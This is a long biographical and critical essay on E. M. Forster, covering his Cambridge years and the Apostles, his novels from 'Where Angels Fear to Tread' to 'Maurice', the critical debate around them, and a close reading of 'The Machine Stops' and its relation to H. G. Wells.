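# E. M. Forster: the career of the novelist who wrote "The Machine Stops"

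## Cambridge, the Apostles and the first years of writing

Edward Morgan Forster (1879–1970) was an English novelist and essayist whose best-known books, including *Howards End* (1910) and *A Passage to India* (1924), deal with middle-class manners and the harm they do. In 1909 he published "The Machine Stops", a story about people who live alone underground and depend on a machine that nobody can repair. Many readers now treat it as the beginning of technological dystopian fiction. The story is closer to his other work than it looks, because its characters have given up direct contact with one another, the thing Forster had come to value most as a student at Cambridge.

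He could write without a profession because his family had money. His father, an architect, died of tuberculosis in 1880 and left £7,000. When his great-aunt Marianne Thornton died in 1887, she left £2,000 to his mother, Lily, and £8,000 in trust for him (about £900,000 in 2025). The Gardner Museum's *E. M. Forster*, a detailed biographical entry, says he hid how well off he was and describes him on leaving Cambridge as "in the unfortunate position of not needing to earn his living". "Unfortunate" is fair, because he had no idea what to do next and nothing forced him to decide. The Thorntons had belonged to the Clapham Sect, a group of reformers within the Church of England, and Forster kept their social conscience after giving up their religion.

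From 1893 to 1897 he attended Tonbridge School in Kent as a day boy, living with his mother. According to the chronology in *The Cambridge Companion to E. M. Forster* (Bradshaw, 2007), he was bullied and generally unhappy there. According to the Gardner Museum entry, Forster later claimed to have been unhappy, but he had friends at the school, began to love the classics there and left with the prizes for Latin verse and the English essay. How he remembered the school mattered more to his writing than what happened there. He turned Tonbridge into Sawston School in *The Longest Journey* (1907), where the boys mercilessly torment one of their schoolmates, and in 1926 he wrote that Englishmen left such schools "with well-developed bodies, fairly developed minds, and undeveloped hearts".

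Forster arrived in the autumn of 1897 at King's College, Cambridge, which had a radical reputation. He lodged in the town for a year and then had two rooms in college. He read classics and in 1900 took a second in the tripos, the Cambridge honours examination, though he again won prizes for Latin verse and for an English essay. The college renewed his exhibition (a minor scholarship), and he stayed for a fourth year to read history. During that year he wrote essays for a King's magazine, *Basileon*, and began a novel, "Nottingham Lace", about a young man who encourages another to reject conventional thinking, but he later abandoned it. A second in history in 1901 ended any thought of remaining in Cambridge.

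### The Apostles

The Cambridge Conversazione Society, better known as the Apostles, is a secret discussion society that George Tomlinson, later the first Bishop of Gibraltar, founded in 1820. The nickname comes from its twelve original members. King's College, Cambridge's *A Cambridge Secret Revealed* describes how it worked. Members considered a candidate without his knowledge, and in the early days they had to choose him unanimously. A new recruit heard the society's history, signed "the Book", a leather-bound diary that every earlier member had signed, and swore a vow of secrecy called the curse. Members who had graduated or become fellows became "Angels", and every few years the society invited all of them to a secret dinner.

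The Apostles met on Saturday evenings in a member's college rooms, over coffee and sardines on toast, which they called whales. One of them read a paper, standing on the hearthrug if the room had one. The others debated it, and then everyone voted on a question that, as a point of honour, was only loosely connected to the one they had debated. They drew lots for the next week's speaker and topic, and fined anyone who failed to deliver a promised paper. They kept the papers in a cedar chest called the Ark, which Oscar Browning, Forster's history tutor at King's, had designed and paid for in 1886.

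The Apostles elected Forster in February 1901, according to Bradshaw, and the Gardner Museum entry also gives 1901. The King's College, Cambridge catalogue, *The Papers of Edward Morgan Forster*, puts his election in his first year, which is probably a slip. According to the Gardner Museum entry, he replaced the philosopher G. E. Moore and joined six members, including the mathematician G. H. Hardy, the critic Desmond MacCarthy and H. O. Meredith. His first paper was titled "Are Crocodiles the Best of Animals?", and the title suggests that it asked a silly question about a serious subject, what makes one thing better than another.

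Bradshaw credits the society with Forster's friendships with Leonard Woolf, Lytton Strachey and John Maynard Keynes. None of them was a member when he joined, and he left England within months, so he probably got to know them well only later, as an older member who kept in touch with the younger ones. These friendships brought him into the Bloomsbury Group, the circle of London writers, artists and thinkers that formed around former Apostles and the women they knew, especially Virginia Woolf. In a Prospect essay on Moore, the biographer Ray Monk lists six Bloomsbury figures who had been elected to the Apostles: Keynes, Strachey, Saxon Sydney-Turner, MacCarthy, Leonard Woolf and Forster.

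### The cow

The first chapter of Forster's *The Longest Journey* gives the best sense of how such people talked. Some undergraduates are sitting in the dark in the rooms of Rickie Elliot, the novel's hero, discussing whether objects exist only when somebody looks at them, with a cow as their example. Ansell, the cleverest of them, keeps lighting matches, dropping them on the carpet and declaring that the cow is there. He says it will be there whether he is in Cambridge or Iceland or dead. When someone objects that he has not proved it, Ansell answers that he has proved it to himself, and the other speaker says he has proved the opposite to himself.

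One of them then tries combining the two views. Suppose he and Ansell are both in the meadow with the cow, which stays if Ansell leaves but goes if the speaker leaves. If the speaker leaves and Ansell stays, the speaker's rule means the cow has to vanish while Ansell is looking at it. So "there for me" and "not there for you" doesn't settle the question, since there is only one meadow and the cow is either in it or not. The others protest that this is quibbling. The speaker cheerfully agrees, and they go quiet and try "honestly to think the matter out".

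Rickie says nothing because he finds the discussion too difficult. He looks out of the window and imagines herds of cows all over Europe in the dark, and more further east, where the sun is rising. Then he realizes he has missed the point, because if the cow is not there, neither are the fields. Somebody at the piano asks what would happen if an objective cow had a subjective calf. Then Agnes Pembroke, whom Rickie had invited for the weekend and forgotten, walks in. She turns on the electric light and sees a tea-party.

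The scene is not a record of a meeting, since Forster does not name the society and there is no paper and no vote, but some details point towards the Apostles. Ansell holds forth from the hearthrug and is still standing on it after the rest have fled. The novel's dedication is one word, "Fratribus", Latin for "to the brothers", and Apostles addressed one another as brethren. The scene shows people saying absurd things and caring about the answer. The narrator is fond of this manner and also laughs at it ("It is all very interesting, but at the same time it is difficult"). Rickie came out of a great public school cold and friendless, and within a year he has a room full of people he likes.

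### Wedd, Dickinson and Moore

Nathaniel Wedd, Forster's classics tutor at Cambridge, was an Apostle and an open enemy of organised religion. When people complained that he played croquet on Sundays, he said he deplored a faith so fragile that it could not survive the click of the balls. Forster wrote that he owed to Wedd, more than to anyone, "such awakening as has befallen me". As an example, he recalled Wedd saying in a lecture that we all know more than we think. This was a relief to Forster, whose teachers had always told him that he knew less than he pretended. According to King's College, Cambridge, Wedd also encouraged him to become a writer.

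Goldsworthy Lowes Dickinson, whose biography Forster would write in 1934, gave him friendship more than encouragement. Dickinson was also an Apostle, taught political science as a fellow of King's, and had written *The Greek View of Life* (1896). The Gardner Museum's *G. Lowes Dickinson*, which reprints D. E. Martin's entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, records his belief that fellows should encourage close friendships with undergraduates. His friendship with Forster began in 1898 and lasted until Dickinson died. Writing about him later, Forster recalled a Cambridge where body and spirit, work and play, life and art, "pairs which are elsewhere contrasted", were one.

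For Moore's influence on Forster, we have to rely on critics. According to Humanist Heritage's *G.E. Moore*, his *Principia Ethica* (1903) argues that goodness is a quality we grasp by intuition and cannot define in terms of anything else, whether happiness or duty to God, and that the best examples of it are friendship and the enjoyment of beauty. People understandably connect this with Forster, a novelist for whom friendship and art come first. *Virginia Woolf among the Apostles* argues that Moore's ethics underlie the writings of a whole group of friends, including Forster, but warns that "personal relationships and aesthetic pleasures" is too short a summary of what Moore taught them.

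The dates make it unlikely that Forster got much of this from Moore directly. He filled the place Moore had left in the Apostles, and *Principia Ethica* appeared two years after he had finished at Cambridge. Rosenbaum, in *Bertrand Russell in Bloomsbury*, names MacCarthy, Strachey, Leonard Woolf and Keynes, but not Forster, as the Bloomsbury Apostles who were closer to Moore than to Bertrand Russell, the society's other leading philosopher. Forster probably learned of Moore's philosophy by talking with his friends, some of whom revered Moore.

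It is also open to dispute how much of Moore's hold on them was philosophical at all. Reviewing Paul Levy's book on Moore, The Spectator (1979) agreed with Levy that the awe came more from the integrity of Moore's character than from the content of his philosophy. Rosenbaum objects to this kind of account, since it reduces the Apostles to their personal entanglements, when the quality they themselves thought essential was the pursuit of truth. In Forster's case the two views come closer than they do elsewhere. What reaches a person through friends is likely to be a habit of mind, and insisting on the truth, even at the cost of good manners, is just how Ansell behaves. (He refuses to shake Agnes's hand.)

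Critics disagree about which philosopher lies behind the argument over the cow. Around the turn of the century Moore and Russell broke with Idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on mind, and argued that facts are in general independent of anyone's experience of them. Rosenbaum thinks Forster put this Realism to literary use, and that the difference between knowing and what is known is fundamental to his fiction. On that reading Ansell speaks for Moore. An essay in The London Magazine sides instead with Forster's biographer P. N. Furbank, who thought the philosopher was George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century bishop who held that to be is to be perceived. It adds that the scene is about imagination and the sort of reality that a story has. The essay seems right about Rickie, who loses the argument because he is busy imagining cows. But the two readings seem compatible. By Rosenbaum's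 account, Moore was attacking the subjectivity of Idealism, and Berkeley's formula is highly subjective, so a student who argued against Berkeley in those years would have sounded much like Moore whether or not he had read Moore's work.

The outlook Forster took away from Cambridge is usually called liberal humanism, the view that individuals, personal relations, tolerance and free thought matter more than institutions, creeds or systems. His loss of faith came first, and the Cambridge Faculty of English's *EM Forster* traces the stress on the personal and the human in his later novels to his questioning of Christian morality at King's. Furbank reports that Forster counted his emancipation from Christianity as the first great discovery of his youth, and his love for Meredith, his fellow Apostle, in the winter of 1902–3 as the second. Forster called himself a humanist in later life, so at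 least that part of the label is his own, and Humanists UK's *E M Forster* quotes his remark "I do not believe in Belief". He was aware that a trust fund made such views easier for him to hold, and inherited money is one of the subjects of *Howards End*.

### Travel, teaching and first publications

In October 1901 Forster and his mother put their belongings in store and left for a year in Italy. They stayed first in Florence, at the Pensione Simi beside the Arno, where the view gave him the idea for *A Room with a View* (1908). He began writing it in Rome that December. The following spring, at Ravello, he wrote "The Story of a Panic". He later said he had planned to bring some middle-class Britons to picnic in a remote spot and have them offend the god Pan, so that they would be terrified without knowing why. Much of his early fiction similarly puts the people he had grown up among in places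 where their manners don't help them.

In the spring of 1903, Forster went on a three-week cruise round the Greek islands with other King's men. The Gardner Museum entry describes the cruise as a time of supreme happiness, and says it made him feel the loss of King's as sharply as he had felt the loss of his childhood home. He had begun to see that he wanted the company of men who were his intellectual equals more than anything else, and he missed Cambridge when he wrote about it in *The Longest Journey*.

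When he returned from Italy in the autumn of 1902, Forster began teaching a weekly Latin class at the Working Men's College in Great Ormond Street, London, where Dickinson's father had also taught. He was still lecturing there in 1908. In the autumn of 1903 he began giving extension lectures, courses that the universities put on for adults who were not enrolled students. Between then and 1911 he gave eleven of them for Cambridge, under the title "The Republic of Florence", in places such as Harpenden, Lowestoft and Harrow. From 1908 he also lectured occasionally for the University of London. He did some private tutoring too, and in 1906 he coached a young Indian, Syed Ross Masood, in Latin before Masood went up to Oxford. Their friendship eventually led to *A Passage to India*. Forster had private means and did not need to make a career of teaching, but it put him in regular contact with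 people who studied after work.

His Cambridge friends also gave him somewhere to publish. In 1903 Wedd, Dickinson and the historian G. M. Trevelyan helped to found the *Independent Review*, a political and literary monthly that Forster described as "an appeal to Liberalism from the left to be its better self". His first published story, "Albergo Empedocle", appeared that December. The title is Italian for a hotel named after Empedocles, the Greek philosopher of Sicily, so it recalls both of his journeys. The modest success of the story and an article about Greece encouraged him to return to the drafts of *A Room with a View*. He put them aside again in July 1904 to write another Italian novel, *Where Angels Fear to Tread*, and had almost finished it by the end of the year. He spent the spring and summer of 1905 in Pomerania, then part of Germany, tutoring the daughters of the novelist Elizabeth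 von Arnim, while the *Independent Review* ran a long story of his in three instalments. He came home that September, a month before the publication of *Where Angels Fear to Tread*, his first novel.

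## The six novels, 1905 to 1924

Forster published five novels in his lifetime, four of them between 1905 and 1910 and the fifth in 1924. A sixth, *Maurice*, came out in 1971, the year after he died. In all six, a character raised within a set of conventions meets a person or place that offers more direct experience. Only some of these characters manage to connect with what they find, and the plots differ mainly in the obstacles they face.

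*Where Angels Fear to Tread* (1905) deals with family respectability. Lilia Herriton, a young widow from the dull English town of Sawston, goes to Italy and marries Gino Carella, a dentist's son. Her in-laws send her brother-in-law Philip to prevent the marriage, but he arrives too late. Lilia is miserable with Gino and dies giving birth to a son. Philip goes back for the baby with his sister Harriet and Lilia's friend Caroline Abbott. He and Caroline both come to like Gino, and when Caroline watches Gino bathe the child, she sees how much he loves it. Harriet, who likes nothing in Italy, steals the baby, and it dies when their carriage overturns. Philip falls in love with Caroline, but she tells him she loves Gino. The Manchester Guardian complained of "a persistent vein of cynicism", though it thought the cynicism did not go deep.

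*The Longest Journey* (1907) opens in the Cambridge rooms of Rickie Elliot, who marries Agnes Pembroke and becomes a master at Sawston School. He learns that Stephen Wonham, a rough young man from Wiltshire, is his half-brother, and Agnes persuades him to keep quiet. Rickie assumes that Stephen is the son of the father he hated. When he finds out that Stephen is really the son of the mother he adored, he leaves Sawston with him, and later dies pulling the drunken Stephen off a railway line. Forster liked this book best of his novels. He said in *E. M. Forster, The Art of Fiction No. 1* (1953), a Paris Review interview conducted at King's in 1952, that Rickie represented him more than any other character did.

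*A Room with a View* (1908) is the most cheerful of the six novels. Lucy Honeychurch and her cousin Charlotte Bartlett arrive at a pension in Florence and find that their rooms have no view. An old man, Mr Emerson, offers to exchange rooms with them, which Charlotte considers ill-bred. His son George kisses Lucy on a hillside covered in violets, and Charlotte hurries her away. Back in England, Lucy gets engaged to Cecil Vyse, who admires her as he would a painting. She breaks off the engagement and lies to everyone about the reason, until Mr Emerson makes her admit that she loves George. The book became Forster's most widely read novel. He based Charlotte on his Aunt Emily, and said that his whole family read the book without noticing the resemblance.

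Virginia Woolf summed up the early novels in pairs in *The Novels of E. M. Forster* (1927): "Sawston implies Italy; timidity, wildness; convention, freedom; unreality, reality." She found the scheme a little too simple in the first book, though she loved the book's freshness. She also pointed out how much Forster cares about ordinary facts, such as Lilia being lectured for falling off her bicycle on a Sunday evening.

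### Howards End

*Howards End* (1910) is a condition-of-England novel, which examines the state of English society through characters from different classes. It centres on three households. Margaret and Helen Schlegel and their brother Tibby are half German, care about books and music, and live on inherited money. The Wilcoxes are business people with a fortune from the colonies. Leonard Bast is an insurance clerk who reads to improve himself and lives with Jacky, a former prostitute. Chapter six, which introduces Leonard, begins "We are not concerned with the very poor", a sentence that the critic Alfred Kazin (1992) thought only an Englishman could have written.

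Margaret knows that her freedom depends on money. She and Helen have £600 a year each, and she tells her aunt that people like them "stand upon money as upon islands". Leonard, who has no such income, meets the sisters when Helen takes his umbrella by mistake, and they befriend him. Henry Wilcox tells them that Leonard's company is about to fail, so they advise Leonard to leave it. He takes a worse-paid job and then loses it. The company turns out to be sound, but Henry does not feel responsible.

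By then Henry's first wife, Ruth, has died, leaving a note that gives her country house, Howards End, to Margaret. The Wilcoxes burn the note. Henry later proposes to Margaret without telling her about it, and she accepts him. The novel's epigraph, "Only connect", comes from her hopes for this marriage. She thinks that Henry, ashamed of his passions, has kept them apart from his practical life, and that he would be whole if he could join "the prose and the passion".

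It also has a harder meaning, which is to apply to yourself the rule you apply to other people, and Henry can't do it. Margaret discovers that Jacky was once his mistress, and forgives him. But when Helen, furious at what has happened to the Basts, spends a night with Leonard and becomes pregnant, Henry refuses to let her sleep at Howards End. "You shall see the connection if it kills you, Henry!" Margaret tells him. Only a disaster changes him. Leonard comes to the house to confess, Henry's son Charles attacks him, a bookcase falls on him, and his weak heart stops. Charles goes to prison. Henry breaks down and agrees to leave the house to Margaret, who will pass it on to the son Helen had with Leonard. The Schlegels and the Wilcoxes end up under one roof, but without Leonard, who had badly wanted to enter the Schlegels' world.

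The same failure to connect explains why motor cars are so unpleasant in the book. Early on, Charles drives through a village, covers it in dust, and wonders when they will learn to tar the roads. On the way to a family wedding, the Wilcox cars run over a girl's cat, and the men drive on, leaving the servants to deal with the girl. Margaret jumps out of the moving car. Developers pull down the Schlegels' London house to build flats, and on the last pages Helen looks across the meadows at a line of "red rust" and says London is creeping towards them. Forster modelled the house Howards End on Rooks Nest, near Stevenage, where he had lived as a boy. In 2023 work began on a large housing estate there.

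The Manchester Guardian praised the "feminine brilliance of perception" in *Howards End*. D. H. Lawrence wrote to Forster that he had made "a nearly deadly mistake" in treating business people so kindly. Virginia Woolf admired almost everything in the novel but called it a failure, because Forster was too fair to every side to "come down with greater force on one precise point".

### Fourteen years without a novel

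Forster kept writing after *Howards End*, but he couldn't finish or couldn't publish what he wrote. In the novel *Arctic Summer* he set a civilized man against a heroic one. He told the *Paris Review* interviewers that he abandoned it because he had never settled what would happen. He thought a novelist needs "a solid mass ahead", some large event that the story must go round, over or through.

Forster spent six months in India in 1912–13, travelling part of the time with Dickinson and the poet R. C. Trevelyan, and visited Syed Ross Masood, his former Latin pupil. The Cambridge Faculty of English's *5th December* says that he had fallen in love with Masood. Forster first got to know Indian and Islamic culture through him, and Aziz, the Muslim doctor in *A Passage to India*, probably owes a good deal to Masood. By his own account, Forster began the novel in 1912.

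Then another book displaced it. In 1913 he visited Edward Carpenter, a socialist poet who lived in Derbyshire with a working-class man, George Merrill. The visit inspired *Maurice*, a novel about love between men. In *Selected entries in E.M. Forster's 'Locked Diary' concerning Maurice*, from King's College, Cambridge, he dates the book's birth to 13 September 1913 and ends the entry with Carpenter's name three times. He had written most of it by July 1914. He showed it to Meredith, whom he had loved ten years before, and Meredith despised it. Forster wrote that he could bear this, but that Meredith "did not seem to think it mattered".

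During the First World War he worked for the Red Cross in Alexandria, tracing missing soldiers. In October 1916 he wrote his friend Florence Barger a letter about his first sexual experience, but never sent it. *8th October*, from the Cambridge Faculty of English, quotes him as saying that in sex, as in everything, "one is really after intimacy". He described his wish to write about such feelings as a torrent "of which the novel is only one splash". The next year he fell in love with Mohammed el Adl, an Egyptian tram conductor. El Adl was dying of tuberculosis when Forster last saw him, in 1922. By the time Forster finished his novel about friendship under British rule, he had formed close attachments to two men who lived under it.

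In 1921 he went back to India as private secretary to the Maharajah of Dewas, a small Hindu state, and took the manuscript with him. He found that what he had written "wasn't India at all", and compared the effect to sticking a photograph on a picture. He could write the book only after he left India, but his stay in Dewas gave him the Hindu festival that fills much of the last part.

### A Passage to India

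Near the beginning of *A Passage to India* (1924), Aziz and his friends in the town of Chandrapore argue about whether an Indian can be friends with an Englishman. That evening, in a mosque, Aziz shouts at an Englishwoman because he thinks she has kept her shoes on. She has taken them off, and the two part as friends. She is Mrs Moore, the mother of Ronny Heaslop, the city magistrate. Adela Quested, who has come to India with her to decide whether to marry Ronny, wants to see the real India. An official garden party meant to bring Indians and the English together goes badly. Cyril Fielding, who runs the government college, then gives a tea where the guests do talk to one another. There Aziz invites the two women to the Marabar Caves rather than to his shabby bungalow, which he is ashamed of.

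The caves are bare, and every sound in them produces the same dull echo. Mrs Moore panics in the first one, and afterwards the echo destroys her faith, because it makes noble and filthy words sound alike. Aziz and Adela climb on without her. Adela, who has just realized that she does not love Ronny, asks Aziz whether he has more than one wife, and he is so embarrassed that he ducks into a cave to recover. She goes into a different one and then runs down the hill, believing that he has assaulted her.

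The police arrest Aziz, and the English unite against him, except for Fielding, who says that Aziz is innocent and becomes an outcast among them. At the trial Adela goes over the day in her mind, finds that she cannot see Aziz following her into the cave, and withdraws the charge. Forster never decided what had happened to her. He told a friend that it was either a man, the supernatural or an illusion, and that he had deliberately kept his own mind "a blur" about which.

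Fielding then takes Adela in and talks Aziz out of claiming damages from her. Aziz comes to believe that Fielding did this so he could marry her for her money, but Fielding in fact marries Mrs Moore's daughter. Two years later the two men go riding and clear this up, but Aziz still says they cannot be friends until the English have left India. Fielding asks why they can't be friends now, since both want it, but their horses swerve apart.

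In the earlier novels, people who get past their upbringing have at least a chance of connecting. Forster tested his faith in personal relations hardest in *A Passage to India*. Fielding has got past his upbringing before the story starts, and Aziz is already warm. Their friendship is real, but Fielding belongs to a ruling class that can put Aziz on trial because an Englishwoman has accused him, and neither man can change that by being kinder.

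Forster denied that *A Passage to India* was a political book. Murdoch University quotes him as saying that politics had made it sell, but that it was about "something wider", the human search for "a more lasting home". The novel won the James Tait Black Memorial Prize. The friendship between Aziz and Fielding alarmed some early critics. Woolf thought Aziz was Forster's most imaginative character, and asked what he would write next.

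### Maurice and the end of the novels

He lived for another 46 years but published no more novels. *Maurice* stayed in manuscript, and he kept revising it into his eighties. Maurice Hall, an ordinary young man from the suburbs, falls in love at Cambridge with Clive Durham, who returns his love but rules out sex. Clive later decides that he prefers women, and marries. Maurice becomes a stockbroker and tries to cure himself by hypnosis. Then Alec Scudder, the under-gamekeeper on Clive's estate, climbs a ladder into Maurice's bedroom. After much fear about class and blackmail, Maurice gives up his job and social position to live with Alec.

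*Maurice* has the most complete connection of all the novels. Forster was determined to end it happily, but he feared that doing so would expose the book to prosecution, since sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. When the novel appeared in 1971, C. P. Snow called the ending "artistically quite wrong", and Philip Toynbee found the book "deeply embarrassing". George Steiner thought *Maurice* made *A Passage to India* look greater by comparison, because the caves in the later novel suggest a sexual force that *Maurice* describes only vaguely.

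In a 1958 BBC interview quoted by FlaglerLive, Forster said that he had "dried up" after *A Passage to India*, partly because "the old vanished world with its homes and its family life" had gone and he could not put the new one into fiction. In his diary for 31 December 1964, he gave a different reason, writing that he would have been more famous if he had written, "or rather published", more, "but sex has prevented the latter" (quoted in Bradshaw, 2007, *Forsterian sexuality*).

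The Advocate's *Gay Sex Halted E.M. Forster's Career* (2010) reports a cruder explanation, that his creative drive weakened after he lost his virginity in Egypt. The dates don't fit, because he finished his most admired novel several years later. He also kept writing stories about love between men, though these too had to wait until after his death to be published. On this account, he stopped publishing novels because he wasn't free to publish what he wanted to write.

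An obituary essay in The New York Review of Books (1970) suggests that Forster may have failed to imagine a fictional world in which his values had lost, and so turned to criticism and essays to defend them directly. Some of his remarks about his methods suggest a simpler difficulty, that he may have run short of characters. He told the Paris Review interviewers that his books held only people he liked, people who annoyed him and "the person I think I am". He could easily have exhausted that range, especially if the law kept him from writing honestly about himself. The two reasons Forster himself gave, the vanished world and the forbidden subject, seem compatible, and together they explain most of why he stopped writing novels.

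### Objections, and Trilling's defence

Woolf complained mainly about how Forster moves from fact to symbol. She says he builds a solid suburban villa and then, at the critical moment, wants light to shine through it. She thinks Ibsen could do this because he chose a few relevant facts and put the audience in the right mood from the start. Forster records too much and too literally, so when the bookcase falls on Leonard, the reader stops to ask what it means and then doubts both the bookcase and the meaning.

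Woolf seems right that the bookcase is a clumsy way to say that culture has crushed a poor man. It is harder to agree with her complaint that she doesn't know what the caves stand for, because Adela and Mrs Moore don't know either, and their confusion drives the plot. The New York Review essay offers another reply, describing Mrs Wilcox and Mrs Moore less as symbols than as priestesses in touch with something the others can't hear. Woolf herself thought that the double vision was becoming single in *A Passage to India*.

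Readers have also found his couples hard to believe in, especially Helen and Leonard. Forster more or less agreed, saying that he had wanted to surprise Margaret, and therefore the reader, and that "too much may have been sacrificed to this". According to another essay in The New York Review of Books, he said he did not understand how sexual intercourse took place until he was thirty, by which time he had written three novels about love and marriage. He turned thirty in January 1909, so ignorance of the facts can't explain why Helen and Leonard are unconvincing, though inexperience might. Margaret and Henry are less open to the objection, since Helen also finds their marriage baffling. Many of the convincing attachments in his novels, such as Aziz's with Mrs Moore and with Fielding, are friendships.

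The Indian writer Nirad Chaudhuri attacked *A Passage to India* in 1954 as a political essay that had helped the British disclaim responsibility for India. The New York Review essay answers that politics is only the setting in which the characters live. That seems to understate its role, since the plot depends on who can arrest whom. Later postcolonial critics, who study how European writing about colonies served or resisted empire, extended the criticism. Edward Said argued in *Culture and Imperialism* that the novel lets readers feel affection for some Indians while treating Indian politics as Britain's business. He also took the failed friendship as a sign that Forster thought East and West could not be reconciled. Benita Parry objected that Forster's mysterious India leaves no room for the country's long traditions of science, mathematics and law.

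There is a fair answer to Said on the friendship. Aziz says that he and Fielding will be friends once the English have gone, so British rule separates them, and it can end. Parry's point is harder to answer. Forster said that he would not have left the central event a blur in a novel about any other country, but felt justified in doing so because his theme was India. He was treating mystery as a property of the place, as Parry accuses him of doing.

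The most influential case for Forster came from the American critic Lionel Trilling, whose book on him appeared in 1943, when American publishers were reissuing the novels. According to Time's *Forster and the Human Fact*, many people then did not know whether Forster was alive. Trilling argued that a barricade runs across each novel, with good on one side and evil on the other, but that Forster's comic manner keeps undermining it. Time quotes Trilling as writing that the plot says "Wash ye, make yourselves clean", and the manner murmurs, "If you can find the soap."

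Trilling concluded from this that Forster, though a liberal all his life, was "at war with the liberal imagination". Liberals, he thought, like to believe that if one side is wrong the other must be right, and Forster refused to assume this. The Schlegels, for example, are the liberals of *Howards End*, and their kindness leads to Leonard losing his job. Gino stands for everything Sawston lacks, but Forster also makes him coarse, vain and rather impressed by respectability. Trilling called this quality moral realism. Irving Kristol, reviewing Trilling in *The Moral Critic*, explained it as knowing that good and evil are more often mixed together than opposed.

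Trilling also thought that Forster had refused to be great, preferring a relaxed manner that let him notice what a more strenuous writer would miss. A reviewer in The Spectator (1944) doubted this, calling the theme of *A Passage to India* "audaciously great" and attributing any smallness or lack of dignity in its characters to that theme.

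## "The Machine Stops" and its place in his fiction

Forster published "The Machine Stops" in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review*, a magazine published by Archibald Constable, in November 1909, a year after *A Room with a View* and a year before *Howards End*. Jerz's Literacy Weblog's *Nov. 1, 1909* gives its length as a little over 12,000 words, so some people call it a long short story and others a novella. Forster left it out of his first collection, *The Celestial Omnibus* (1911), and didn't reprint it until 1928, as the first story in *The Eternal Moment*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Forster, E M*, the two books were combined as his *Collected Short Stories* in 1947. An American edition appeared that July, and Kirkus Reviews' *The Collected Tales of E.M. Forster* (1947) called the stories "often fascinating, often morbid".

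### How people come to depend on the Machine

In "The Machine Stops", Vashti lives underground in a six-sided room with an armchair, a reading-desk and many buttons, which she presses for food, clothes, music, literature and a bath of imitation marble. She knows several thousand people and talks to them through a plate that glows blue and shows their faces. When her son Kuno calls from the other side of the earth, she tells him she can spare five minutes. He asks her to visit him, and she objects that she can see him already. But she can't tell whether he looks sad, because the Machine does not transmit nuances of expression. Her bed is too big, but beds are the same size all over the world, and a smaller one would mean vast alterations to the Machine. People already adapt to the Machine in small ways while it is still working perfectly.

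They have also come to despise first-hand experience. Vashti spends her days collecting "ideas", mostly other people's. When she takes an air-ship to see Kuno, a passenger drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the manual that everyone owns. In his room the floor would have lifted it back to him. Instead of picking it up, he feels the muscles of his arm to find out what went wrong. Later, Vashti swerves away from a sunbeam and is outraged when the attendant puts out a hand to steady her. She looks down at the Caucasus and then at Greece, decides that neither has any ideas, and covers the window each time. Her dismissal of Greece is a bitter joke by Forster, who had read classics at King's.

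Kuno, by contrast, has some strength, although the authorities kill babies who seem likely to grow too strong. He builds it up by pacing the railway platforms and holding his pillow at arm's length. By walking, he learns that "near" means a place he can reach quickly on foot, not one a train can reach quickly. He finds a ventilation shaft left over from the building of the city, climbs it, and bursts out into a grassy hollow in Wessex, the old kingdom in the south of England. The outer air hurts him, so he lies beside the hole, breathing the air that escapes from below.

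Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, closes the leak. It sends up long white worms that drag Kuno back underground, along with the ferns, the brushwood and everything else they can move. He tells Vashti that a woman came to help him and that a worm killed her. Vashti believes that nothing higher than ferns and grass can live on the surface, and decides he is mad. The Central Committee, which governs this world, has threatened him with Homelessness, which means being put outside to die, because he found his own way out.

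Over the next few years the Committee abolishes respirators, the breathing masks needed on the surface, and hardly anyone minds. A few lecturers complain that they have lost their subject matter, but they find that audiences like a lecture on the sea just as much when it is compiled from earlier ones. One of the most admired lecturers tells his audience to beware of first-hand ideas and to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of eight other minds. Religion returns too, although people avoid the word. Vashti used to kiss the Book in private, half ashamed. Now people pray openly to the Machine, or to whichever part of it impresses them most, such as the lifts.

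By this time nobody understands the whole Machine. In *The Eternal Moment, and Other Stories*, Forster (1928) writes that people serve it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. This is the most carefully thought-out step in the story. The designers left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered some of them, but no one can any longer work out how a fault in one part of the Machine will affect the others.

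Kuno, whom the authorities have moved to a room near his mother's, calls to tell her that the Machine is stopping. She laughs at him. Gasping sighs have begun to spoil her music, and she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. When it does nothing, she asks how to complain to the Central Committee and learns that she must go through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. In time she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Others get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. They can't get used to going without sleep, so they protest when the beds fail to appear all over the world. People suspect sabotage until the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The admired lecturer asks everyone to sympathise with it and wait for it to recover.

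The Machine has one safeguard against faults, and when that safeguard fails, complaints go to the people in charge of it. Patience makes things worse, because people stop reporting a defect once they are used to it.

The light dims and the air turns foul. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. Then the communication system breaks down everywhere at once. The hum that people have heard since birth stops, and the silence kills many thousands of them. Vashti's door still opens because it has its own simple hinge. Outside, people are fighting around the electric bells, trying to summon trains. She and Kuno find each other in the dark, and he kisses her. He tells her that people live on the surface, that he has spoken to them and loved them, and that humanity has learnt its lesson. An air-ship crashes down through the city and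 kills them both.

Kuno's claim that humanity has learnt its lesson is a doubtful comfort, because the people who have learnt it are dying. Those on the surface were either never there to learn it or had already been thrown out by the Committee. In the master's thesis *E.M. Forster's Short Stories*, Kerns (1968) also thought it debatable whether humanity would ever learn. Only Kuno says that the surface people exist, though nothing in the last pages suggests that Forster wanted readers to doubt him.

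### Wells and Butler

In the preface to his collected stories, Forster explained what had provoked "The Machine Stops", but the wording differs between editions. Kerns quotes the American text as "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H. G. Wells". LitCharts' *The Machine Stops* quotes the British one as "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H.G. Wells". Neither version names a book, so neither is enough to support the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's claim that Forster acknowledged he was attacking *A Modern Utopia* (1905).

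*A Modern Utopia* is still the best candidate for the Wells "heaven" that Forster was reacting to. In it Wells recommended a rational World State, and Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, argues that Forster responded to the book at almost every level. Glenn (2015), in *Radium Age 100 (39)*, proposes *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899) instead, because its Londoners live underground on many levels connected by a vast rail network. That looks much more like Forster's cities. But it would be odd to call the London of that novel a heaven, since the hero wakes to find a few rulers exploiting everyone else.

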